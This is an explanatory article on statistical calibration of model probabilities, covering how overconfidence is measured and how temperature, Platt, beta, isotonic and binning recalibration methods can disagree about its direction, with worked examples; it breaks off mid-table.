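# Does the choice of recalibration method change whether a model is judged overconfident?

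## What does it mean to call a model overconfident?

Many machine-learning models attach a probability to their output. A spam filter might give an e-mail a 0.9 probability of being junk, and a language model might report 80% confidence in a trivia answer when asked. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and the observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 800 of 1,000 answers given at 80% confidence should be right. If only 650 are right, most people would call the model overconfident, and if 900 are right, underconfident.

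The idea comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their probability and counts how often it rained. In the group at 40 to 49% it rained 8 times out of 15, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. The same bookkeeping works for a model that answers questions. Here are invented figures for 200 yes-or-no questions, on which the model used only three levels of confidence:

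| Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | +0.10 |

The calibration curve shows how often a model is actually right at each probability it states, and the fourth column estimates it. Plotting that column against the first gives a reliability diagram. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, while points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. Real models rarely repeat exactly the same probability, so analysts usually group nearby probabilities into bins and plot the averages.

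### Measures with and without a direction

The simplest summary is the mean gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. In the table that is 0.835 − 0.805 = +0.03, so the model is slightly overconfident on average. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, took this definition from psychology and applied it to 11 language models. Across their question sets, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, a mean gap of 9 points.

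The most common summary in machine learning is a different one, the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. For the table, ECE is (40 × 0.10 + 60 × 0 + 100 × 0.10) / 200 = 0.07. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether the error comes from overconfidence or underconfidence. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which are 0.05 and 0.02 in the table. Their sum is the ECE of 0.07, and their difference is the mean gap of 0.03.

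ECE has no sign, so it is easy to assume the wrong direction out of habit. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) describes a check of Laya, a released model whose published documentation reported an ECE of 0.213 in a way that suggested concern about overconfidence. The size was correct, but average confidence was 0.553 and accuracy was 0.767, a mean gap of −0.214, so the model was underconfident, and in every bin. When all bins err in the same direction, ECE equals the absolute mean gap, however the bins are drawn.

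Two other measures score each prediction separately, so they need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Log loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both, and both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer at 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.90, compared with 0.36 for a wrong answer at 0.60. The corresponding log losses are 3.00 and 0.92, and a wrong answer at 1.0 has an infinite log loss.

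Neither score measures calibration alone. The model in the table has a Brier score of 0.161. If it had stated 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 instead, its score would be 0.154, so miscalibration accounts for only 0.007. The rest reflects how poorly the model separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. A model that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% is perfectly calibrated, yet its expected Brier score is 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions, uses that score as a baseline, and five of the models did worse.

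### What the probability is about

A model's probability can be either the chance that its chosen answer is right or the chance that a named event happens, such as rain or a heart attack. On a yes-or-no question, the probability that the chosen answer is right is never below 0.5 if the model picks the more likely answer. The probability of a named event can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a forecast with a 0.2 chance of rain expresses 80% confidence that it will not rain.

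Converting the probability of an event into confidence in the more likely outcome is easy, but it can change the verdict on whether a model is overconfident, underconfident or neither. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to half of a set of events, of which 75% happen, and 0.1 to the other half, of which 25% happen. The average forecast and the event rate are both 0.5, so there is no mean gap. In terms of confidence, however, the forecaster was 90% sure every time and right 75% of the time, and so was overconfident.

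Conversely, forecasts can be too high on average while confidence nearly matches accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 equally often, and the events happen 59% and 21% of the time, respectively. The average forecast is 50%, which is 10 points above the 40% event rate. But a forecast of 0.3 means 70% confidence that the event won't happen, so the forecaster's confidence is always 70%. The forecaster is right 59% of the time when forecasting 0.7 and 79% of the time when forecasting 0.3, which averages to 69%.

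On a reliability diagram for event probabilities, a point below the diagonal means that the forecast was too high. At a forecast of 0.7 this is overconfidence, but at 0.3 it is underconfidence, because the forecaster should have been more sure that the event would not happen. Berta and colleagues therefore call a model overconfident wherever the outcome it favours is less likely than it predicted. An overconfident model's curve then lies above the diagonal for forecasts below 0.5 and below the diagonal for forecasts above 0.5.

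### Several errors under one name

Even when it is clear what the probability is about, writers use "overconfident" for errors that need different corrections, including a positive mean gap, over-extremity (probabilities too close to 0 and 1) and over-prediction (event probabilities too high across the whole range). Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give a medical example of over-prediction in *Calibration*. Two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk ranked patients by risk about equally well, but one overestimated the risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

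Log-odds make it possible to tell these errors apart. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). It is 0 at *p* = 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and −2.2 at 0.1, so it stretches out the ends of the scale, where a small change in probability is a large change in odds. The linear-in-log-odds model assumes that the true frequency and the stated probability lie on a straight line on this scale:

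$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{true frequency})=\alpha\cdot\mathrm{logit}(\text{stated probability})+\beta$$

A slope α below 1 means the probabilities were too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they were too cautious. An intercept β below 0 means the event probabilities were too high, and an intercept above 0 means they were too low. For example, a shift of β = −1.1 divides the odds by three. No correction is necessary when α = 1 and β = 0. The letters are not standard, and some medical papers swap them.

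| True frequency when the forecast is: | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-extreme only (α = 0.5, β = 0) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Over-predicting only (α = 1, β = −1.1) | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Both (α = 0.5, β = −1.1) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

You cannot tell pure over-extremity from pure over-prediction by looking only at the forecasts of 0.9. When a forecaster has both faults, the errors cancel at 0.1, so those forecasts are exactly right.

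Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, use the same model and point out that, because of the shift, one must find the probability of the non-event by correcting the probability of the event and subtracting the result from 1. Correcting the non-event probability directly gives a different answer, whereas with a pure stretch both methods give the same answer.

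Data from people show that slope and intercept move separately. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, asked 300 novices for the probability that pictured white blood cells were of a cancerous type. The novices were severely over-extreme, with average slopes of about 0.28. At that slope and an intercept of 0, a stated 0.9 goes with a true frequency of about 0.65. Their intercepts were slightly above 0, which means they also under-predicted cancer a little, so their overconfidence did not mean that their probabilities were too high overall. After one group practised alongside a cautious neural network, that group's slope rose to 0.55, while slopes in the two comparison groups barely changed. The intercepts moved to about zero in all three groups. The network was right on about 94% of the images and was underconfident, since its probabilities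 were too moderate for that accuracy.

The errors can also occur together. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients and tested on 4,888 others in Innsbruck. The slope was 0.63 and the intercept −1.04, so the predicted risks were both too extreme and too high on average. They also warn that a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 do not guarantee a calibration curve close to the diagonal.

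A model's confidence may be wrong in only one part of its range. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats overconfidence as a function of confidence, so one model can be overconfident at some values and underconfident at others. On the 200 invented questions, for example, the model is underconfident at 0.60 and overconfident at 0.95. An overall verdict on such a model depends on how much weight each part of the range is given.

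*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses "overconfident error" differently, to mean a single wrong answer whose confidence exceeds some threshold. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers with 0.95 confidence will make about 50 such errors, so their existence alone is not evidence of miscalibration.

### Reading a repair as a diagnosis

A recalibration map is a function, fitted on labelled examples, that corrects a model's probabilities. If the best available correction pulls them towards 0.5, it is natural to conclude that they were too extreme. People routinely draw that conclusion from a fitted temperature above 1 (temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number) or a slope below 1. Some definitions make the link explicit. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites one on which an expert is overconfident if shrinking all forecasts towards the uniform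 distribution by a constant factor would improve the expert's score. Berta and colleagues similarly measure the size of the error by how much the best possible recalibration would improve a suitable score.

This makes the judgment of overconfidence depend on choices about recalibration, including the scoring rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* compares a forecast of 0.01% when the truth is 1% with a forecast of 40% when the truth is 41%. Squared error penalizes the two mistakes about equally, but log loss penalizes the first over 170 times as much as the second. An expert whose errors lie mostly near 0 and 1 may therefore look far worse under log loss than under squared error.

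The other choice is the recalibration family, the set of maps available to the method. For the 200 invented questions, if the only permitted correction is a temperature, the value with the lowest log loss is about 1.5. It lowers every confidence, taking 0.95 to 0.88, 0.80 to 0.72 and 0.60 to 0.57, although the model was right on 70% of the questions at 0.60. If the method may also add a shift, the best slope is about 0.33 and the intercept about +0.8. This map takes 0.95 to 0.85 but raises 0.60 to 0.72. Both fits indicate over-extremity, but the first implies that the model was too sure on its least confident answers, and the second that it was not sure enough. The positive intercept is also misleading by itself, since it suggests that the probabilities were too low when average confidence was in fact too high. An intercept fitted together with a slope gives the correction at a stated 0.5,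 and its sign shows the average error only when the slope is held at 1.

When must temperature, Platt, beta, isotonic and count-based corrections agree on the direction of a model's error, and when can they contradict each other on the same data?

A second question about the data is whether using one scaling factor for all questions hides errors that differ by domain, by difficulty, or by how serious a mistake would be. All of these corrections usually treat two answers with the same confidence alike, whatever the questions were. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there.

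Pooling inputs can, at least in principle, completely hide errors that run in opposite directions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, simulated three clusters of inputs, with true log-odds one unit below the model's in the first, equal in the second and one unit above in the third. The pooled reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. A temperature fitted to the pooled data would be close to 1 and leave both errors in place.

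## What do temperature, Platt and beta scaling assume?

Temperature, Platt and beta scaling all correct probabilities with smooth curves. An analyst can adjust one number in a temperature map, two in a Platt map and three in a beta map, and normally picks the values that give the lowest log loss on labelled examples. For a stated probability *p* with two possible outcomes, the maps are:

| Map | Corrected probability | Leaves *p* unchanged when | Sign of over-extremity |
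|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | σ(logit(*p*)/*T*) | *T* = 1 | *T* above 1 |
| Platt, on the log-odds | σ(*a*·logit(*p*) + *b*) | *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | *a* below 1 |
| Beta | σ(*a*·ln *p* − *b*·ln(1−*p*) + *c*) | *a* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0 | *a* below 1 near 0, *b* below 1 near 1 |

σ(*x*) = 1/(1+e^(−*x*)) turns log-odds into a probability. In the Platt map, *a* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the linear-in-log-odds model. In the beta map, *b* is instead a second slope and *c* is the intercept.

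*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) points out that each family contains the simpler ones. A temperature map is a Platt map with *a* = 1/*T* and *b* = 0, and a Platt map is a beta map with two equal slopes. On a plot of true log-odds against stated log-odds, temperature scaling assumes a straight line through the origin, Platt scaling assumes any rising straight line, and beta scaling allows a curve. If the assumption is wrong, the fit still produces parameters for the best curve in the family, but that curve may not describe the model's actual errors. Isotonic and count-based maps take more of their shape from the data.

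### Temperature

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by *T*, which is the same as raising the odds to the power 1/*T*. At *T* = 2, the odds for a forecast of 0.9 fall from 9 to 3, so the forecast becomes 0.75, and a forecast of 0.1 rises to 0.25. Values of *T* above 1 pull forecasts towards 0.5, and values below 1 push them away. A forecast of exactly 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so no value of *T* can correct it, even if events forecast at 0.5 happen only a quarter of the time.

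It is possible to work out which errors decide whether the fitted *T* is above or below 1. Log loss is convex in 1/*T*, so it has a single minimum, and its gradient at *T* = 1 shows on which side the minimum lies. The best *T* is above 1 exactly when

$$\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\mathrm{logit}(p_i)>0$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If *p* is the confidence in a chosen answer, this is the mean gap with each answer weighted by its log-odds. For the 200 invented questions in the previous section, the answers at 0.60 contribute −1.6 to the sum, those at 0.80 contribute nothing and those at 0.95 contribute +29.4. One answer at 0.95 has about seven times the weight of one at 0.60. A temperature above 1 therefore means that the model was too sure on balance, with the most extreme probabilities counting most.

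With more than two options, temperature scaling works on the model's logits, which in this setting are the raw scores $z_k$ that it gives to the options before converting them to probabilities. The conversion is called the softmax, and the temperature goes inside it:

$$q_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

An analyst who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to sum to 1. The order of the options never changes, so accuracy stays the same. As *T* grows, all the probabilities approach 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of options.

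This version uses every option's probability, so it can correct two answers with the same confidence by different amounts. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 on two questions. On the first question, one other option has the remaining 0.4, and on the second, four other options have 0.1 each. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.55 on the first question and 0.38 on the second.

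The softmax and two-outcome formulas can move the same confidence in opposite directions. If four options have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, a softmax temperature of 2 lowers the top one to 0.27. Applying the two-outcome formula to the top probability alone, at the same temperature, raises it to 0.40, because that formula moves it towards 0.5. So *T* above 1 means that the top answer's probability was too high only if the softmax formula was used or the confidence was above 0.5.

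Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, fitted temperatures to Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. On 270 twelve-option questions, Laya's average confidence was 94.7% and its accuracy was 72.2%, and the fitted temperature was 4.20. Half of the original confidences on these questions were at least 99.9%. After correction, the middle 80% of confidences lay between 41% and 93%. On 681 questions with three to five options, Laya was underconfident by about 5 points, and the fitted temperature was 0.75. Both temperatures are applied in addition to the ones Laya already uses.

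The model was clearly overconfident in the twelve-option group, but the size of the fitted temperature depended on the number used to replace probabilities of 0. The stored probabilities had only four decimals, and nearly all of these questions had at least one option at exactly 0. Since the logarithm of 0 is infinite, Khan and Misri had to replace the zeros with a small number. Using 10⁻⁹ gave the temperature of 4.20, whereas 10⁻⁶ gave 2.84 and 5 × 10⁻⁵ gave 2.25. A temperature of 4 therefore does not necessarily indicate worse overconfidence than a temperature of 2, even for the same model and questions.

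### Why one parameter seemed enough

Temperature scaling became a standard method after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017) tested it on 19 combinations of network and dataset. The data included photographs of birds and cars, house numbers, news articles and film reviews. Before correction, ECE was typically between 4% and 10%.

Their explanation for the overconfidence was that a large network can keep reducing its training log loss after it classifies nearly every training example correctly, just by becoming more confident. In one 110-layer network, log loss on test images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

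A single temperature reduced ECE in 18 of the 19 cases. The exception was a set of Reuters news articles on which ECE was already below 1%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, the 110-layer network's ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Guo and colleagues also tried more flexible corrections. Vector scaling gives each class its own slope and intercept, but the fitted slopes were almost identical, and ECE on the same network was again 1.3%. Guo and colleagues concluded from the slopes that the miscalibration was "intrinsically low dimensional", so one number could correct most of it. Matrix scaling, which lets every logit affect every class, has thousands of parameters on a problem of this size. It overfitted and raised ECE to 25.5%.

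That is good evidence that those networks did not need a separate scaling factor for each class. It is weaker evidence that rescaling the logits is the right kind of correction in general, because vector and matrix scaling are also linear in the logits and the networks are nearly a decade old. Silva Filho and colleagues give a simulated counterexample with three classes, in which temperature scaling improved calibration over part of the range for two classes and worsened it elsewhere. The three classes had differently shaped calibration curves, but temperature scaling applied the same temperature to all of them.

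### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) designed his method for support vector machines, classifiers whose score is a signed distance from a decision boundary. These scores are not probabilities, so after training the classifier, he fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to convert them. *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng) gives his formula as 1/(1+exp(*Af*+*B*)), where *f* is the score. Because *Af* has no minus sign, a higher score means a higher probability only when the slope *A* is negative. Anyone comparing published slopes has to check this sign convention first.

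The score is now usually a neural network's logit or the log-odds of a stated probability. The slope then rescales the score as a temperature would, and the intercept lets the map change a forecast of 0.5.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, describe a case where Platt scaling's intercept probably mattered. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a language model's answers were right. About 80% of the answers were right, but training gave them less weight than wrong answers, which was one reason the classifier's scores were too low. If such weights balance the two groups exactly, they subtract about 1.4 from the log-odds, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right gets a score of 0.5. A Platt intercept of 1.4 raises that score back to 0.8, while temperature scaling leaves it at 0.5. Platt scaling reduced the classifier's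 ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the ranking of the answers.

A simple statistical assumption leads to the Platt formula. Suppose that the scores of right answers and of wrong answers both follow normal distributions with the same variance. The log-odds of being right are then a linear function of the score, with slope

$$a=\frac{\text{mean score of right answers}-\text{mean score of wrong answers}}{\text{variance within each group}}$$

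If the scores are normally distributed log-odds that average 2 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones, with a variance of 2 in each group, the slope is 0.5. The probabilities are too extreme because much of the variation in the scores has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Normal distributions with equal variance give a straight line, but other distributions can too.

Lin and colleagues proved that Platt's fitting problem is convex, so a reliable algorithm will find the best slope and intercept. A finite best slope always exists partly because Platt replaced outcomes of 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values. With ten positive examples, each 1 became 11/12. Many later versions keep the exact 1s and 0s. If every right answer then has a higher confidence than every wrong one, a steeper curve always fits better and the slope grows without limit. Khan and Misri came close to this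 on one small group of questions, where a standard fitting routine produced slopes as large as 79,820 in absolute value until they limited the size of each step. A slope this large suggests a problem with the data or the algorithm and is not evidence of extreme underconfidence.

### A second method called Platt scaling

Some papers define Platt scaling as σ(*a*·*p* + *b*), putting the probability itself into the sigmoid instead of its log-odds. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) and *From Uncertainty to Precision* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues, 2024) both do this, while Guo and colleagues use the logit. The two versions are different families of functions, and their slopes have different meanings.

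The main problem with using *p* directly is that no choice of *a* and *b* leaves all probabilities unchanged. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the curve with the lowest log loss is about σ(5.2*p* − 2.6). It moves a correct 0.75 to 0.79 and a correct 0.99 to 0.93, so it makes some forecasts more extreme and others less. The slope of 5.2 doesn't indicate underconfidence, because a slope of 1 has no special meaning in this family. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) notes that the error remains even with unlimited data when the original probabilities were perfect.

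In *Beyond sigmoids* (2017), Kull, Silva Filho and Flach tested naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats its inputs as independent pieces of evidence, on a dataset of vowel sounds. The classifier was already quite well calibrated, and fitting a sigmoid to its probabilities made both log loss and the Brier score worse.

This version also has the wrong shape for correcting probabilities that are too extreme. The calibration curve for such probabilities is shallow in the middle and steep near 0 and 1, while a sigmoid in *p* is steepest in the middle. In a simulation by Silva Filho and colleagues, this version corrected an underconfident model well but did little for an overconfident one. A sigmoid fitted to the log-odds doesn't have this limitation, so a report that "Platt scaling failed" may apply to only one of the two versions.

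### Beta scaling

Kull and colleagues proposed beta scaling, which they call beta calibration, as a replacement for the sigmoid in *p*. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, whereas a normal distribution has no limits, so they assumed that the scores in each class follow beta distributions instead. A beta distribution lives on the interval from 0 to 1 and can lean towards either end. Dividing one beta density by another gives

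$$\frac{p^{a}}{(1-p)^{b}}\times\text{constant}$$

and taking the logarithm gives the beta formula in the first table. As with the normal distributions behind Platt scaling, only this ratio has to be right. The fit is an ordinary logistic regression with two inputs, ln *p* and −ln(1−*p*). The slopes must not be negative, or the map could turn higher forecasts into lower ones.

The two slopes act at different ends of the scale. Near 0, ln *p* is a large negative number and ln(1−*p*) is almost zero, so *a* dominates. Near 1 the roles swap and *b* dominates. More precisely, the slope of the map on the log-odds scale at any point is

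$$a(1-p)+b\,p$$

This is a weighted average of *a* and *b*, equal to (*a*+*b*)/2 at a forecast of 0.5. When *a* = *b*, it is the same at every forecast, and beta scaling reduces to Platt scaling on the log-odds.

With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1.5 and *c* = −0.69, the beta map leaves 0.5 unchanged, raises 0.1 to 0.16 and raises 0.9 to 0.94. The forecaster's probabilities were too low at both ends, which made them too extreme at the low end and not extreme enough at the high end. A single beta fit can correct both errors, but a temperature map cannot, because it always moves 0.1 and 0.9 in opposite directions.

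Kull and colleagues also explain how probabilities can become too extreme. If Naive Bayes receives two copies of a perfectly calibrated feature, it counts the same evidence twice, which doubles the log-odds and turns a correct 0.8 into 0.94. The beta map with *a* = *b* = 1/2 and *c* = 0 exactly restores the correct probabilities. This map is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 2, so the simplest of the three families can correct this kind of error.

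In a comparison on 41 datasets with seven types of classifier, no other method was ever significantly better than beta scaling on log loss or the Brier score. For one version of AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers and tends to push probabilities to the extremes, beta scaling had an average rank of 1.27 on log loss. The sigmoid averaged 2.41, isotonic regression 3.12 and no correction 3.20.

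These results are strong evidence against putting *p* into a sigmoid, the version Kull and colleagues tested, but weaker evidence for using two separate slopes. When they compared full beta scaling with simpler variants, including the one with *a* = *b*, the full version was sometimes better and sometimes only tied for best.

Because the beta family includes the identity map, which leaves every forecast unchanged, Kull and colleagues also use it to test calibration. They measure the area between the fitted curve and the diagonal, then check whether a calibrated model would be likely to produce an area that large. Like ECE, the area has no sign, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also weights every part of the scale equally, even where the model makes few forecasts. Kull and colleagues acknowledge that the best beta map can lie close to the diagonal even when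 the true calibration curve does not, so passing the test does not prove that a model is calibrated.

### The three maps on the same answers

The previous section gave the best temperature and Platt fits for the 200 invented questions. This table adds the beta map with the lowest log loss:

| | Parameters | 0.60 becomes | 0.80 becomes | 0.95 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share actually right | | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
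| Temperature | *T* = 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Platt, on the log-odds | *a* = 0.33, *b* = 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Beta | *a* = 1.81, *b* = 0.03, *c* = 1.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Temperature scaling divides this by 1.5 to get 1.96, which is a probability of 0.88. Platt scaling multiplies it by 0.33 and adds 0.8 to get 1.77, which is a probability of 0.85. Beta scaling calculates new log-odds of 1.81 × ln 0.95 − 0.03 × ln 0.05 + 1.75, or about 1.75, which is a probability of 0.85.

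The beta map matches all three groups exactly because it has three parameters for three levels of confidence, so the match is no evidence that it would work on new questions. Its parameters are also easy to misread. The lowest confidence in the data is 0.60, so *a* = 1.81 does not show that the model was underconfident near 0. Between 0.60 and 0.95, the map's slope on the log-odds scale falls from 0.74 to 0.12, so it is below 1 throughout. On yes-or-no questions, confidence in the chosen answer is normally above 0.5, so *a* usually describes an end of the scale with no data.

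## What do isotonic and count-based maps assume?

Isotonic and count-based maps depend less on a fixed formula than temperature, Platt and beta scaling do. "Count-based" refers to two procedures. One counts real outcomes among past answers with similar confidence. The other treats a stated probability as a summary of a number of observations, then adds imaginary observations at the overall average rate.

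### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. Among all non-decreasing functions *g*, it picks the one that minimizes

$$\sum_i \left(y_i-g(p_i)\right)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the model's confidence in answer *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this function by averaging. It starts with each answer's own outcome, in order of confidence. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their joint average, and it continues until the values never fall. Here it is on eight invented answers:

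| Confidence | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool 0.60 and 0.65 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool 0.80 and 0.85 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.70 to that block | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The last step is needed because the second pooling leaves a value of 1 at 0.70 followed by a lower value, 1/2. Two of the three answers in the combined block were right, so its value is 2/3.

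Isotonic regression goes back to Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955), who showed in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information* that it gives the maximum-likelihood estimates. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) note in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that the same curve is best under a very broad class of scores. Switching from log loss to squared error can change a fitted temperature but not the isotonic curve.

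The isotonic fit also depends only on the order of the confidences, so applying a temperature first doesn't change the fitted values, and a confidence of exactly 1 needs no special treatment. If a model was right on 70% of the answers it gave with 100% confidence, and less often on the rest, isotonic regression lowers 1.0 to 0.70. Temperature scaling leaves that confidence at 1.0 because its log-odds are infinite.

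If accuracy falls as confidence rises, the isotonic map hides part of the error. Suppose a model is right on 80% of its answers at 0.7 confidence and on 60% of an equal number at 0.9. The map pools the two groups and assigns both an accuracy of 0.70. The answers at 0.7 then look calibrated, although the model was underconfident by 10 points. The answers at 0.9 look overconfident by 20 points instead of 30.

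### Gaps and end points

Isotonic regression doesn't determine the values between neighbouring confidences. For a new answer at 0.58, any value from 0 to 1/2 is consistent with the fit above. Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.30, while taking the value of the nearest confidence gives 0.50. Software commonly extends the end values, here 0 and 1, to confidences below 0.55 and above 0.95.

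The 0 comes from a single wrong answer. If the model later gives a right answer at 0.55, its corrected probability is 0 and the log loss is infinite. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, fitted isotonic maps to six classifiers with 1,000 calibration examples each, and all six had infinite log loss on new data. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, found that isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 3.7% on average across 21 classifiers but slightly worsened log loss.

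A common remedy is to replace 0 and 1 with values slightly inside the range. Vovk and colleagues mention another, suggested by a reviewer, which adds an imaginary wrong answer above the highest confidence and an imaginary right answer below the lowest. In the example, the three answers with the lowest confidence then get 1/2 and the five with the highest get 2/3. In a sample this small, such a precaution can reverse the direction of the correction. The plain fit raised the answers at 0.90 and 0.95 to 1, and the new fit lowers them to 2/3.

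### From a curve to a verdict

An isotonic fit has no single parameter to compare with 1, so judging whether the model is overconfident requires another rule. The simplest is to use the average correction, which is −0.125 in the example and suggests overconfidence. However, this adds no information beyond the mean gap. On the data used for the fit, the average correction is always the mean gap with its sign reversed, because each block's value is the share of right answers in that block.

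Another way to judge overconfidence is to check where the curve lies above or below the diagonal. The plain fit lowers the six lower confidences and raises the two highest, so the model is overconfident in the lower part of the range and underconfident at the top. The verdict also varies across the range for the 200 invented questions from the earlier sections. Their shares of right answers already rise with confidence, so isotonic regression returns those shares unchanged. If every question counts equally, the average correction is −0.03 and the model is slightly overconfident, but if the three confidence levels count equally, the corrections of +0.10 and −0.10 cancel and the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident.

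Any flat stretch of an isotonic curve that crosses the diagonal makes the forecasts at both ends look too extreme, even if the stretch is flat only because there were too few forecasts to show a rise. Dimitriadis and colleagues fitted isotonic curves to 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger. For one forecasting system, every forecast from 0.40 to 0.81 received the same corrected value of 0.48. Taken literally, this means the forecasts were too extreme by 8 points at 0.40 and by 33 points at 0.81.

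To separate real errors from noise, Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate outcomes as if every forecast were correct, refit the curve many times and plot the range that contains 90% of the results. A curve that stays inside this band gives little evidence of error. Testing the corrected probabilities on the data used for the fit is uninformative, because *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that their calibration error on that data is always zero.

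With plenty of data, pooling adds little error. Aavola (2025), in *In-Depth Analysis of Miscalibration In Binary Classification*, simulated 10,000 outcomes from each of five known calibration curves and repeated this 100 times. The average error of the isotonic fit stayed within about 0.03 everywhere. On the steepest curve, the fitted values tended to be slightly too high just before the jump and slightly too low just after it, as expected when a block includes answers from both sides.

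### Counting in bins

Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, sorted the training examples by score and cut them into ten bins of equal size. The method assumes that the true frequency is about the same throughout each bin. Unlike isotonic regression, it doesn't require the frequencies to rise with the score, but the analyst has to choose the bins in advance.

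The number of bins can change the verdict. With two bins of four answers, the shares of correct answers in the example are 1/2 and 3/4, and every confidence falls. With four bins of two, the shares are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so the confidences of 0.90 and 0.95 rise. The average correction is −0.125 both times. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that using 9, 10 or 11 bins gave drastically different reliability diagrams for another set of real forecasts for Niamey.

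An empty bin has no observed frequency, so the analyst must supply one. Aavola used the average outcome over the whole calibration set. The correction for an empty bin then depends entirely on outcomes in the other bins.

Bins with only a few answers are a more common problem. If a bin contains *k* right answers out of *n*, one can smooth its frequency by adding α imaginary right answers and β imaginary wrong ones:

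$$\frac{k+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

These imaginary answers are called pseudo-counts. Suppose the model stated a confidence of 0.90 for every answer in a bin, and all of them were right:

| Pseudo-counts | 3 right out of 3 | 30 right out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
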